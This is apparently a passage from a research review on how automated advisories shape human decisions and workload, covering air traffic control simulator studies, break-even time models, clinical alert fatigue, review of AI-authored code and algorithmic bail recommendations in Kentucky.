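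Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants relied too much on the highlighting to decide where to look. Although the highlighting recommended no action, it seems to have influenced which aircraft they thought needed action. This is the closest these simulator studies come to showing the reference point that a list of proposals can imply. If an advisory lists six of ten aircraft, an operator may assume the other four are safe. However, the result doesn't show that the number of highlighted aircraft mattered. It also can't show whether participants would have become more watchful after a failure, because each experienced only one.

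### Whether controllers resist advice more than other people

The professional controllers at Shannon appear less willing to accept suggestions than participants in the earlier experiments. They turned down a quarter of their own solutions and more than two-fifths of their colleagues'. In the earlier experiments, analysts chose the option their AI agent favoured in 86% of decisions, and people who screened job applicants followed skewed recommendations up to 90% of the time.

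But these percentages are not comparable, because they depend on how often people would have made the same choice without advice. If advisories had no influence, a controller would accept one only when it matched what she was about to do. She could not be about to carry out both her own earlier solution and a contrasting one for the same conflict, so her acceptance rates for the two would add up to at most 100%. At Shannon, the two rates added up to about 132%.

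The same calculation works for the analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case. They ended up with the agent's option in 94% of cases when it matched their preference and 60% when it did not, a total of 154%. Since they had only two options, the total would have been 100% if the agent had no influence. By this measure, advice influenced the analysts more, but it clearly influenced the controllers too. The controllers accepted a colleague's contrasting solution in 57% of cases, almost as often as the analysts switched to an option they had not preferred. The two groups differed more in how often they accepted advice that matched their own view.

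The controllers' total is only a rough guide. Some had solved different versions of the same conflict in different ways, so a colleague's "contrasting" solution may occasionally have matched one of their own. The analysts also had to reconsider a view they had just stated, whereas the controllers had recorded theirs weeks earlier. And a controller may accept a safe solution because it is good enough, without being anchored on it. Still, the figures do not show that experts simply reject advice while lay people accept it.

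Expertise could explain part of the remaining difference. Experienced controllers can fall back on solutions they have practised, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on their AI. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, showed AI solutions to conflicts to 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. The students expected the AI to have a larger effect on their work performance than the experts did, though this finding is about their opinions rather than their decisions.

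Controllers' actual behaviour suggests the opposite. In the Swedish follow-up, the experienced controllers accepted 95% of advisories and the trainees 72%. This makes expertise a weak explanation for rejection, although it does not show that experience makes controllers more accepting, because the two groups were in different experiments and had only 14 people between them. Suggestions also influenced the analysts, doctors and pathologists, who were experts too. A proper test would give controllers, and novices who had learned the task, the same advisories for the same traffic.

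A more plausible explanation is that the controller already has a competing plan. A controller who has decided to turn one aircraft left can compare the advisory with that decision, and following the advisory means giving up a solution she knows will work. Analysts who had stated a view likewise followed their agent less often than those who had not. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight licensed controllers about an AI advisory for a busy sector. They felt less need for an explanation when the advisory matched their own assessment, which suggests that they would judge it against a view they had already formed.

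The MAHALO advisories offer a partial test of the effect of timing. In Italy, the optimised advisory appeared about 20 seconds into the scenario, before most controllers would have acted. In Sweden, it appeared between 96 and 114 seconds in, after most would have acted. The Italian controllers preferred it to the other advisories in one of the two conflicts. The Swedish controllers liked it least in one conflict, but in the other they agreed with it more than with the group advisory. The late advisory might have done worse in the first Swedish conflict because controllers already had a competing plan, or because it separated the aircraft very widely.

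Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that systems give advice before the operator has decided how to act. This would probably increase acceptance, but if having a plan of their own protects controllers from bad advice, it would also remove that protection. At Shannon, the researchers designed the scenarios so that controllers would not solve the conflict before the advisory appeared. Some may therefore have had no plan when they saw it, which could help explain why they accepted so many solutions unlike their own. An experimenter could test whether having a plan affects acceptance by showing the same advisory for the same conflict at randomly chosen times, and asking some controllers for their plan just before it appears.

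Acceptance rates can also miss partial shifts towards an advisory. Suppose a controller would have kept two aircraft 7 miles apart, the advisory aims for 10.5 miles, and she settles on 8.5. A system that offered only "accept" and "reject" would record a rejection, even though she moved 1.5 of the 3.5 miles towards the advisory. Her weight of advice is about 0.43, close to the average for the pathologists. A controller who would have chosen 10.5 miles anyway would be recorded as accepting the advisory, although it did not change her decision.

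The MAHALO trials came closer to measuring how advisories shift controllers' decisions because controllers could edit an advisory. A controller who changed the advised heading by five degrees still turned the same aircraft in the same direction as the system had suggested, and adjusted only the size of the turn. The trials reported how much controllers' decisions differed from the advisory, but not how much the advisory had influenced those decisions. To measure that influence, researchers would have to compare each final separation with the one the same controller had chosen for that conflict when working alone.

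The same comparison could change how the rejections at Shannon are interpreted. A controller who refused a 20-degree right turn and then turned the same aircraft 10 degrees to the right would count as rejecting the advisory. But if she had turned the other aircraft in the first week, the advisory probably still influenced her.

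## When an advisory saves work and when it adds work

An advisory can spare an operator the time it takes to work out a solution. But she has to check the proposal, and if she rejects it, she still has to find a solution herself. Whether she saves time depends on how long checking and finding a solution take, how often she accepts, and how many of the proposals concern something she needed to decide.

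### A break-even calculation

Suppose a controller takes m seconds to decide how to resolve a conflict on her own and c seconds to check an advisory. When she rejects one, she spends the usual m seconds on her own solution, plus a further r seconds dismissing the proposal and returning to her own line of thought. If she accepts a share p of the advisories, her average time per decision is

c + (1 − p)(m + r).

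The advisory saves time when this is less than m, which means

p > (c + r) / (m + r).

If m is 30 seconds, c is 10 and r is 5, the threshold is 15 / 35, or 43%. A controller who accepts 80% of advisories spends 17 seconds on an average decision. One who accepts 20% spends 38 seconds and would be faster without them.

The acceptance rate needed to save time depends heavily on how hard the decision is. If the controller could have solved the conflict in 12 seconds, she would have to accept 88% of advisories. If it would have taken her a minute, 23% would be enough. The same system can therefore save her time on difficult conflicts but slow her down on easy ones, or help a trainee but hinder an expert. The Shannon controllers accepted 75% of their own solutions and 57% of a colleague's. With these checking and rejection times, either rate would save time on 30-second decisions but not on 12-second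 ones.

Rejecting a suggestion can take an operator considerable time. Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, describe a tool that did not apply a basic rule of US airspace, under which westbound flights cruise at even altitudes and eastbound flights at odd ones. In one case they timed, a controller opened the tool's menu, disliked the altitude it ranked first, and switched to the option for choosing his own after 13.5 seconds. He sent his instruction to the aircraft after 32.1 seconds. Hah and colleagues estimate that a correct suggestion would have saved him about 20 seconds.

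The formula treats the acceptance rate as fixed, but the rate can change with the effort needed to reject a proposal. Beck and colleagues found that people objected less often when each objection took more work. If a designer makes rejection slower, operators may accept more proposals and appear to save time, even though the proposals are no better.

### How unneeded advisories use up the saving

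So far, every advisory has concerned a decision the controller had to make anyway. Now suppose she has ten such decisions, and the system also proposes fifteen interventions that the traffic does not require.

| Situation | Total time |
|---|---|
| Ten needed decisions, no advisories | 300 seconds |
| Ten needed decisions, advisories accepted 80% of the time | 170 seconds |
| The same, plus fifteen unneeded advisories, all rejected | 320 seconds |
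| The same, but she accepts three of the fifteen and carries them out | 365 seconds |

The advisories save her 130 seconds on the decisions she needed to make. Checking the fifteen unneeded advisories takes 150 seconds, so she is 20 seconds slower than she would have been alone. This assumes she can ignore an unneeded advisory once she has checked it. If she has to spend five seconds dismissing each one, her total time rises from 320 to 395 seconds.

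The last row shows how much work anchoring could add. The time spent on a needed intervention doesn't affect the comparison, because she would have to carry it out with or without the advisory, but all the time spent on an unneeded one is extra. Each unneeded intervention takes 15 seconds in the table, which covers giving the instruction, hearing the pilot repeat it and watching the aircraft turn. That time could double if she later has to bring the aircraft back to its route. The turn might also create a new conflict.

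With these numbers, the system breaks even at thirteen unneeded advisories if she rejects them all. If the length of the list leads her to accept one in five, it breaks even at ten. Anchoring therefore lowers the number of unneeded advisories a system can issue before it takes more of the operator's time than it saves. The size of this effect is unknown.

A system's overall acceptance rate can't show whether it saves time, because a controller who rejects a needed proposal still has to solve the problem herself, while rejecting an unneeded one takes only the time to check it. Suppose the system made ten needed proposals and ten unneeded ones, and she accepted eight of the needed ones and none of the others. Her acceptance rate would be 40%, below the threshold of 43%, but she would have spent 270 seconds instead of the 300 she would have needed without the system.

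She could also recover the lost time by checking less. If she gave each of the 25 proposals three seconds instead of ten, and still accepted three unneeded ones, her total would fall from 365 seconds to 190. Her working time alone would make the advisory look like a success, so a study that measures only time cannot distinguish a good advisory from one that operators have stopped checking. In hospitals, the same shortcut is called alert fatigue, where staff who see too many warnings begin to dismiss them without reading them.

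### Choosing which cases to send to a person

In the calculation above, each extra proposal takes the same ten seconds however many there are. But an extra task can also make an operator worse at all her other tasks. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) built a model based on this effect in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*.

In their model, automation estimates the probability that each case in a batch belongs to a certain class, such as hostile aircraft. It then either classifies the case itself or refers it to a person, whose decision is final. The person's accuracy depends on how many cases she receives. She never sees the automation's estimate, so it is not an advisory and cannot anchor her. The model still shows how to decide how many cases should compete for an operator's attention.

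For each case, the automation calculates a referral index, which is the expected loss if the automation decides the case minus the expected loss if the person decides it. The person's expected loss depends on her task load. For any given load, such as eight cases, the best choice is to refer the eight with the highest indices. The automation calculates the total benefit of doing this for every possible load and chooses the load with the largest total.

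The costs from their experiment show why load matters. Labelling a harmless object as hostile cost 8 points and missing a hostile one cost 12. A person who followed the instructions correctly would catch 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of harmless ones. Each object took about 12 seconds, so she could finish ten in a two-minute round. The computer labelled any she did not reach at random. With 15 objects, she would therefore catch about 75% and wrongly flag about 20%. The expected costs for two example objects are:

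| Automation's estimate that the object is hostile | Automation decides | Person decides, with 10 objects | Person decides, with 15 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

With ten objects, the person does better than the automation on both the uncertain object and the fairly certain one. With 15, she still does better on the uncertain object, but the automation should keep the fairly certain one. Referring it to her would add an error-prone decision and take time from the uncertain cases, where she is most useful.

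Kaza and colleagues compared three policies. The optimal policy decides for each batch how many cases to refer and which ones. The static policy always refers the same number but picks the most useful cases. The blind policy also refers a fixed number but picks them at random. In simulations of 25 versions of the problem, the optimal policy cost at least 15% less than the blind policy in every version. It did only slightly better than the static policy, partly because the best number of cases varied little between batches.

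They then tested the optimal and blind policies with people, who classified objects on a simulated radar screen. Of the 15 participants, 14 completed enough of the work to be included. Each did 12 two-minute rounds under each policy, with 30 objects in a batch. The blind policy referred seven objects a round, or 84 in total, and the optimal policy referred between 70 and 100 over its 12 rounds. Costs were lower under the optimal policy (p < 0.001). Because people received similar numbers of objects under both policies, most of the benefit probably came from choosing better objects to refer.

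The blind policy is a weak comparison, however, because few designers would choose cases at random. The static policy would have been a more demanding one, but the researchers did not test it with people. The estimates of human accuracy may also be too high. They came from an earlier experiment with 28 other participants, and the researchers excluded the ten who completed less than 55% of their tasks. If those people were struggling with the load, performance falls faster with task load than it does in the model.

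A designer could apply the same reasoning to advisories by ranking proposals by expected benefit and showing only those that justify the operator's time. The choice between an optimal and a static policy would then affect the reference point as well as the workload. A controller can learn something useful about the traffic from the length of a list that grows as traffic gets worse, but not from the length of a list that always shows the best five proposals. A controller who doesn't know that the number is fixed could still take five as the normal amount of action.

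### Choosing between advice and silence

A system can also decide whether a particular piece of advice is worth giving. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, model a robot that suggests an action to a person, who accepts it with a certain probability and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The value of advising is

(probability of acceptance × value if accepted) + (probability of rejection × value if rejected).

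The robot compares this with the value of saying nothing. Shekhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between bridges. One is safe and gives a small reward, and another is unpleasant to cross but usually leads to a large reward later. The person gives little weight to the future, so she values the safe bridge at 16.6 and the other at about 14.7, and would choose the safe one. When the future is weighted properly, crossing the second bridge is worth about 132.

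If the person is 95% likely to accept the robot's advice to take the second bridge, advising is worth about 126. If she is only 20% likely to accept, it is worth about 40. The robot could instead act alone and choose a third bridge, worth about 120, so advising is better than full autonomy only if she is at least 90% likely to accept. Without advice, she would take the safe bridge, worth 16.6, so advising is better than staying silent if there is any chance she will accept.

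That conclusion depends on the bridge calculation's assumption that nothing is deducted for interrupting her or for the time she spends checking the advice. If an interruption lowered the score by 10 points, advising would beat silence when the probability of acceptance exceeded 10 / (132 − 16.6), or about 9%. If the advice would improve the outcome by only 15 points, she would have to accept it more than two-thirds of the time. The system should then stay silent about small improvements unless she is very likely to accept them, which matches the result for unneeded proposals in the time calculation.

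Shekhar and colleagues also ran the model in a simulated grid with three bridges and five levels of attention. At the starting point, the probability that the person would accept advice rose from 50% at the lowest level of attention to 56% at the highest, and the advantage of giving advice over staying silent rose from 1.2 to 1.7 points. Near the second bridge, the best advice depended on the person's attention. When it was low, the robot did better to steer her away from the bridge, because she was less likely to accept advice to cross and more likely to have trouble crossing.

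The model's acceptance probabilities come from equations rather than data on people, so real operators may behave differently. In the model, people generally accept good advice more often when they are paying attention. But the Shannon controllers accepted more advisories when they were busy, perhaps because they evaluated them less fully. If busy operators accept more advice of every kind, a system that learns from acceptance rates might end up giving the most advice when operators are least able to catch its mistakes.

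### What happened to workload in simulators

Neither model measures the effort that people experience, and studies that measure it disagree. At one end, a 2021 study in the *Journal of Navigation* reported 46.4% lower workload with a conflict resolution aid. A percentage like this is hard to compare with other results because, on a rating scale, it depends on the scale's lowest number. A fall from 5 to 2.7 on a scale of 1 to 10 is a drop of 46%, but the same change would be a drop of 58% if the scale were renumbered from 0 to 9.

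Hah and colleagues found no such saving in their trial for the Federal Aviation Administration. Twelve certified controllers worked in pairs on simulated high-altitude sectors near Kansas City. In each pair, a radar controller directed the aircraft while an associate assisted and planned ahead. In each 50-minute run, traffic rose from well below the normal limit to 50% above it. The pairs worked without the tool, with the tool for the associate only, and with the tool for both.

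Controllers rated their workload every two minutes. The ratings rose steeply with traffic but did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The tool also made no detectable difference to how far aircraft flew or how long they spent in the sector. According to the report's summary, there were fewer short-range conflict alerts when the tool was available, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.108).

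The tool changed how controllers worked. Associates opened the menus for altitude, speed and heading 33 times per run with the tool and 21 times without it, and each visit lasted 5.4 seconds instead of 4.0. These averages imply about a minute and a half of extra menu time in a 50-minute run. Radar controllers used the menus 27 times instead of 18. Some of this extra menu use replaced typing, since controllers without the tool could enter the same commands on a keyboard.

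More time in the menus did not lead to more commands, and the total was about the same in all three conditions. This is weak evidence against the idea that advisories increase the amount of action, because the tool offered a solution only when a controller began to enter an instruction. It did not list aircraft to turn, so controllers had little from which to infer how much action was normal. It also produced few of the unsolicited proposals that use up time in the calculation above.

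Hah and colleagues argue that with more practice, the tool would have reduced controllers' workload. All the controllers said they had received too little training, and their workload ratings fell from day to day, more steeply with the tool than without it. The researchers assume that this trend would have continued. It may have, but the ratings could also have levelled off once the controllers knew the tool as well as the rest of their equipment. Most controllers also said that the tool displayed too much information and required too many steps, and practice would not completely remove either problem.

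An earlier study for the same agency found that automation made controllers feel they were working harder. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested 16 controllers in light and heavy traffic. The controllers used paper flight strips, electronic strips that marked conflicts, or a fuller tool that predicted conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and let them try out a solution before using it. The fuller tool did not propose solutions, so it was not strictly an advisory.

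After each session, controllers said they had worked harder with the fuller tool than with paper strips. Their answers on the NASA-TLX questionnaire showed only weaker trends, towards more time pressure and lower ratings of their own performance with automation. Where expert observers saw a difference between the conditions, however, they rated the controllers' work as better with more automation.

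Inexperience probably explains part of the extra effort, because the controllers had used paper strips for years and had never seen the new tool. The division of labour may explain some of the rest. With the tool, the associate looked at its display more than at the radar, and so had less time to give the radar controller immediate help. Willems and Heiney concluded that associates would probably not use the tool in heavy traffic unless their duties changed. Controllers also trusted it least in heavy traffic, although it worked the same way as in lighter traffic.

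### When people do more without feeling busier

Task load can rise while rated workload stays the same. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025), people supervised six simulated drones searching a town for missing people. The drones flew their own search patterns, while the operator confirmed possible sightings, dealt with faults and adjusted settings such as altitude and speed. In half the 20-minute missions, an adviser displayed up to three recommended actions at a time.

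With the adviser, operators changed the search settings or an area's classification 6.75 times per mission, compared with 2.25 times without it. They also found 20% more targets and covered 26% more ground. The evidence for extra targets is fairly weak, because the p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which can only detect an improvement. The evidence for extra ground is stronger (p = 0.002).

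The overall workload score was 57.5 with the adviser and 58.9 without it. This difference was not significant, and Barr and colleagues conclude that the adviser did not add to operators' mental load. But a non-significant result does not show that there was no difference, and they did not report how large an increase their data could rule out. Some component ratings also changed despite the similar totals. For example, operators rated physical demand about 6 points higher with the adviser, though they gave that scale little weight in the total.

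Of the 6.75 changes, 4.25 came directly from the adviser's recommendations. Operators made the other 2.5 on their own initiative, about the same as the 2.25 they made without the adviser. There is therefore little sign that the recommendations shifted operators' general sense of how often to adjust the settings, which might have led them to make more changes of their own as well. However, the adviser may have used up the opportunities for useful changes, and the experiment did not vary how many recommendations people saw. The extra interventions also seem to have been worthwhile, since results improved, so tripling the number of interventions is not by itself evidence that an advisory has led people to do too much.

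The adviser may have let people do more without reporting more effort by taking over the tiring part of the task, which was noticing that a setting needed attention, and leaving them with a few clicks. People may also keep their effort roughly constant and use any time they save to do the job better. A mission lasted 20 minutes however efficiently they worked, so an operator who dealt quickly with one alert could move on to the next. In such a task, the benefit of an advisory would appear in performance rather than in the workload score.

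Ratings can also understate a heavy workload. In the study by Willems and Heiney, the top of one workload scale meant that a controller would have to leave some tasks unfinished. The researchers saw controllers leave tasks unfinished in heavy traffic, yet the average rating was only moderate. In the conflict resolution trial, controllers missed about 15% of the prompts to rate their workload, and missed more when traffic was heavy, so the averages leave out some of the busiest moments. These missing ratings are unlikely to have hidden a large effect of the tool, because it made no clear difference to how many prompts controllers missed.

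Effort can also rise while the number of actions stays the same. Willems and Heiney review earlier work in which automation replaced physical tasks with monitoring, which is tiring even when little happens. They also cite surveys from the 1980s in which many airline pilots said cockpit automation increased their workload at critical points in a flight. A count of instructions or mouse clicks would miss this effort. Evaluators of an advisory therefore have to record how many decisions operators face, how many interventions they make and how much effort they report.

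### Routine savings and the cost of a failure

An advisory that makes normal work easier may leave an operator less able to cope when it stops working. In Manzey and colleagues' simulated space capsule, people who managed faults with an aid performed better and reported less workload than those without one, and the size of the benefit depended on how much the aid did. But participants who had used the most automated version, which carried out repairs itself, had trouble when they had to manage without it again.

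Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern across 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved. Workload also tended to fall, but less consistently, which fits the mixed simulator results. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it did worse and understood the situation less well.

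The drawbacks seemed most likely to appear when systems went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action, which is the step that turns a conflict display into an advisory. The boundary is not sharp, though, because a system that only directs attention can also cause problems when it fails, as Bowden and colleagues found with their highlighting.

An advisory can add work partly because working out a solution keeps an operator informed. A controller who plans each turn herself has to notice where the aircraft are going and what else might get in their way. If she checks a proposed turn instead, she may look only at the aircraft it involves. When the advisory fails, she has to rebuild her picture of the traffic before she can decide anything. Over months or years, she may also lose practice at finding solutions.

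Willems and Heiney describe an experiment by Endsley and Kaber (1999) that supports this account. People recovered better from a failure when the automation had required them to help carry out the task. They took longer to recover when it had let them line up targets well in advance. An operator who has queued her next few actions may no longer be thinking about the present situation, even though she chose every action herself.

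The other part of the explanation is how organisations use the time saved. In the illustration, a controller who accepts 80% of advisories needs 17 seconds per decision, compared with 30 seconds when she works alone. She can therefore make 17 decisions in five minutes instead of ten. If her managers give her enough traffic to require all 17 and the advisory then fails, she has 510 seconds of work to do in 300. She would fall behind even if she had lost none of her skill and knew exactly what every aircraft was doing.

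Controllers could realistically be given more aircraft once a tool reduces their work, because extra capacity is often the tool's purpose. Hah and colleagues list, as the first potential benefit of conflict resolution advisories, that controllers could handle more aircraft at the same workload. In an earlier experiment they describe, controllers could manage up to 28 aircraft instead of 21 when they sent instructions to most aircraft by data link. If traffic rose by that much, workload ratings would not change after the tool arrived, but controllers would have a third more aircraft to handle during a failure.

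Managers could instead limit traffic to what controllers can handle without the advisory. Controllers would then have spare time in normal conditions and could use some of it to check proposals properly. But the organisation would give up the extra capacity and would find it harder to justify the cost of the system by the time it saves.

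## Evidence from systems in daily use

People who use an advisory system at work may see thousands of its suggestions over several years, and they may be blamed for a bad decision. Records of their work therefore reflect settled habits and real stakes, but rarely show what they would have decided alone. Researchers instead compare people who received different numbers of suggestions, or decisions made before and after a change. These comparisons can mislead, even in very large datasets, because the people or periods may also differ in other ways.

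### Clinicians who receive more reminders

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. When a clinician opened a patient's record, the software reminded her about recommended care, such as a vaccination or a diabetes test. It also warned her of possible allergies and drug interactions when she prescribed. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug warnings a year. She accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

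Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning that the clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats.

Suppose a clinician who sees three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. At the rate of decline in the study, a clinician who sees four would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit. The longer list would lead to slightly less action, whereas we would expect more if clinicians took its length as a sign of how much to do.

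This is weak evidence against anchoring, though, because the study compared different clinicians rather than the same clinician with longer and shorter lists. Low acceptance may also be a cause of the extra reminders rather than a result. If a clinician dismisses a reminder, the software may display it again at the patient's next visit, so clinicians who accept few reminders would see more of them, and more repeats.

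Ancker and colleagues used the data to test two explanations for alert fatigue: that clinicians have too much information to pick out what matters, and that they get used to an alert and stop responding to it. The data showed little sign of the second. Of six reminders introduced during the study, there was only one for which acceptance peaked early and then declined. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

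The evidence for information overload is mixed. Acceptance fell as the number of reminders rose, but it had no detectable link to how many patients or visits a clinician handled. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which is not what we would expect if they were overloaded. The researchers suggest that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they took, might explain this.

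A fall in the override rate after a hospital removes irrelevant alerts doesn't by itself show that a shorter list makes people more attentive. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before such a change and 86% after it. The rate could have fallen even if the pharmacists treated every remaining alert exactly as before, because the hospital had removed the alerts they were most likely to override. To find out whether attention improved, researchers would have to compare responses to the same alerts before and after the change.

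More recent research supports the link between alerts and extra work but does not isolate the effect of the number of alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4, and some staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

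The timing of alerts may matter as well as their number. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose. The reminders in New York also usually appeared when clinicians opened a record, so poor timing may account for some of the low acceptance.

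### More code than people can review

A clinician who is short of time can dismiss a reminder, but in software development the quickest way to deal with a proposal is often to approve it. Programmers submit their changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes become part of the shared code. Reviewing a pull request written by AI is similar to responding to an advisory, because the reviewer accepts, changes or rejects a proposal that came largely from a machine. The difference is that a programmer has usually decided to submit the pull request.

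He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

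AI probably caused only part of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with the output of colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. In their main estimate, AI use at its April 2026 level raised output by a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

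The company's pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them increased by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table applies the study's percentages to an initial 100 pull requests, with rounded figures for 2026.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
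| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 150 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. Most of the additional pull requests received either a human approval without comments or no human review. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

AI therefore saved time for the people who wrote code but added work for the people who reviewed it. The break-even calculation for a controller counted the time saved and the time added for the same person. In a company, those effects fall on different people, so a survey of the people who write code could show a large saving while reviewers fell behind.

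A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically, so part of the fall in human review came from policy.

Reviewers showed little sign of trusting AI-authored code more than other code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. Reviewers seem to have checked less because they had more to check, rather than because they thought AI needed less supervision.

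The study's measures of quality hardly changed. The company merged 91% of pull requests at first and 85% later, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-authored change was merged, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks than a new feature. The study interprets this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and developers only reverse mistakes that somebody notices. Code that is hard to maintain might not cause trouble for years.

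Other research suggests that this company was not unusual. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people had written with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), interviews with developers suggest that a growing number of pull requests may push teams towards AI review. A quarter of the developers used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention. However, 89% checked whether AI's comments on pull requests were valid, so AI review also gives developers more to check.

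### Radiologists who left the AI's results out

Operators can also avoid the work of checking a suggestion by relying on their own judgement. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes this in a field study of a large US hospital. Radiologists in three departments used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer or assess bone age (how mature a child's skeleton looks on an X-ray). Radiologists in only one department regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements.

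The difference seems to have depended on whether radiologists made the effort to understand the results. If an AI gives no reason for marking a spot that a radiologist considers harmless, she has to look again and work out what it might have detected. That can take as long as the original reading, so even an accurate tool may take more of her time than it saves.

Observing people at work can show why they stop using a tool, which a log of accepted and rejected suggestions cannot. But the departments differed in tasks and tools, so the study cannot isolate the effect of effort. Radiologists who left out the AI's results may also have been influenced by them without noticing, as participants were by the figures in the experiment on Olympic matches.

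### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A judge in the US state of Kentucky decides soon after an arrest whether a defendant must pay money to leave jail before trial. A court officer phones the judge, describes the case and may mention the defendant's risk level, which indicates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The level comes from a checklist that gives each defendant between 0 and 24 points. Scores up to 5 are low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. The officer does not tell the judge the score.

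In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the risk scores. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk prediction behind it.

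She analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the change, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Afterwards this share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of about 50%.

Low-risk and high-risk defendants are very different, so Albright also compared defendants on either side of the boundary between 13 and 14 points. After the change, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release defendants just below the boundary without requiring money than those just above it. Only part of this gap was due to the recommendation, because the defendants below the boundary also had a "moderate" label instead of a "high" one and fewer of them had a previous felony conviction. These differences also existed before the change, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2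 points for the recommendation.

Officers did not have to mention the risk level to judges until June 2011. Some of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges starting to hear the risk level rather than from the recommendation.

To estimate how many judges had already used the labels, Albright turned to the boundary between low and moderate risk. The recommendation was the same on both sides of it, so only the label could have a different effect after the change. The gap there was 7.9 points before and 9.9 points after, which suggests that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). The effect of the recommendation is then

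6.2 − 0.2 × L,

where L is the effect of the label at the boundary between moderate and high risk, in percentage points. If the label accounted for the whole of the earlier 6.5-point gap there, L would be 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1. The recommendation's effect therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since judges released only 16% of defendants just above the boundary without requiring money, this is an increase of about 30% to 40%.

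That range allows for uncertainty about how often judges used the labels, but not for chance. The data cover less than three months before the change, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. The 80% also depends on a 2-point difference between gaps that was not statistically significant. As a further check, Albright looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges would have learned almost nothing new about them from a "low" label, yet the share released without paying still rose about 15 points, from 66%.

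The recommendations also set an implicit standard for how lenient judges should normally be. About 90% of defendants had a low or moderate risk level, but before the change judges had released only 32% of all defendants without requiring money. The state could have matched that rate by recommending leniency only for scores below 4, but it recommended leniency for all scores below 14, a much more lenient standard.

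For low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, judges moved only about a fifth of the way towards this standard. The rate rose from 31% to about 46%, while the state recommended 100%.

Judges were about as lenient with high-risk defendants after the recommendations were introduced as before. This is some evidence that the recommendations did not change judges' general sense of how lenient to be, since such a change might have made them more lenient with these defendants too. However, judges may have taken the lack of a recommendation as a hint to be strict, which could have cancelled out such a change.

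Albright's explanation is that the recommendations made lenient decisions less risky for judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the state's recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers some support for the idea that blame matters. It reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards.

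But Albright's data do not rule out that judges anchored on the individual recommendation, which would also have made them more lenient with the defendants it covered. The effort of overriding the recommendation is a less convincing explanation, because a judge could do so by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

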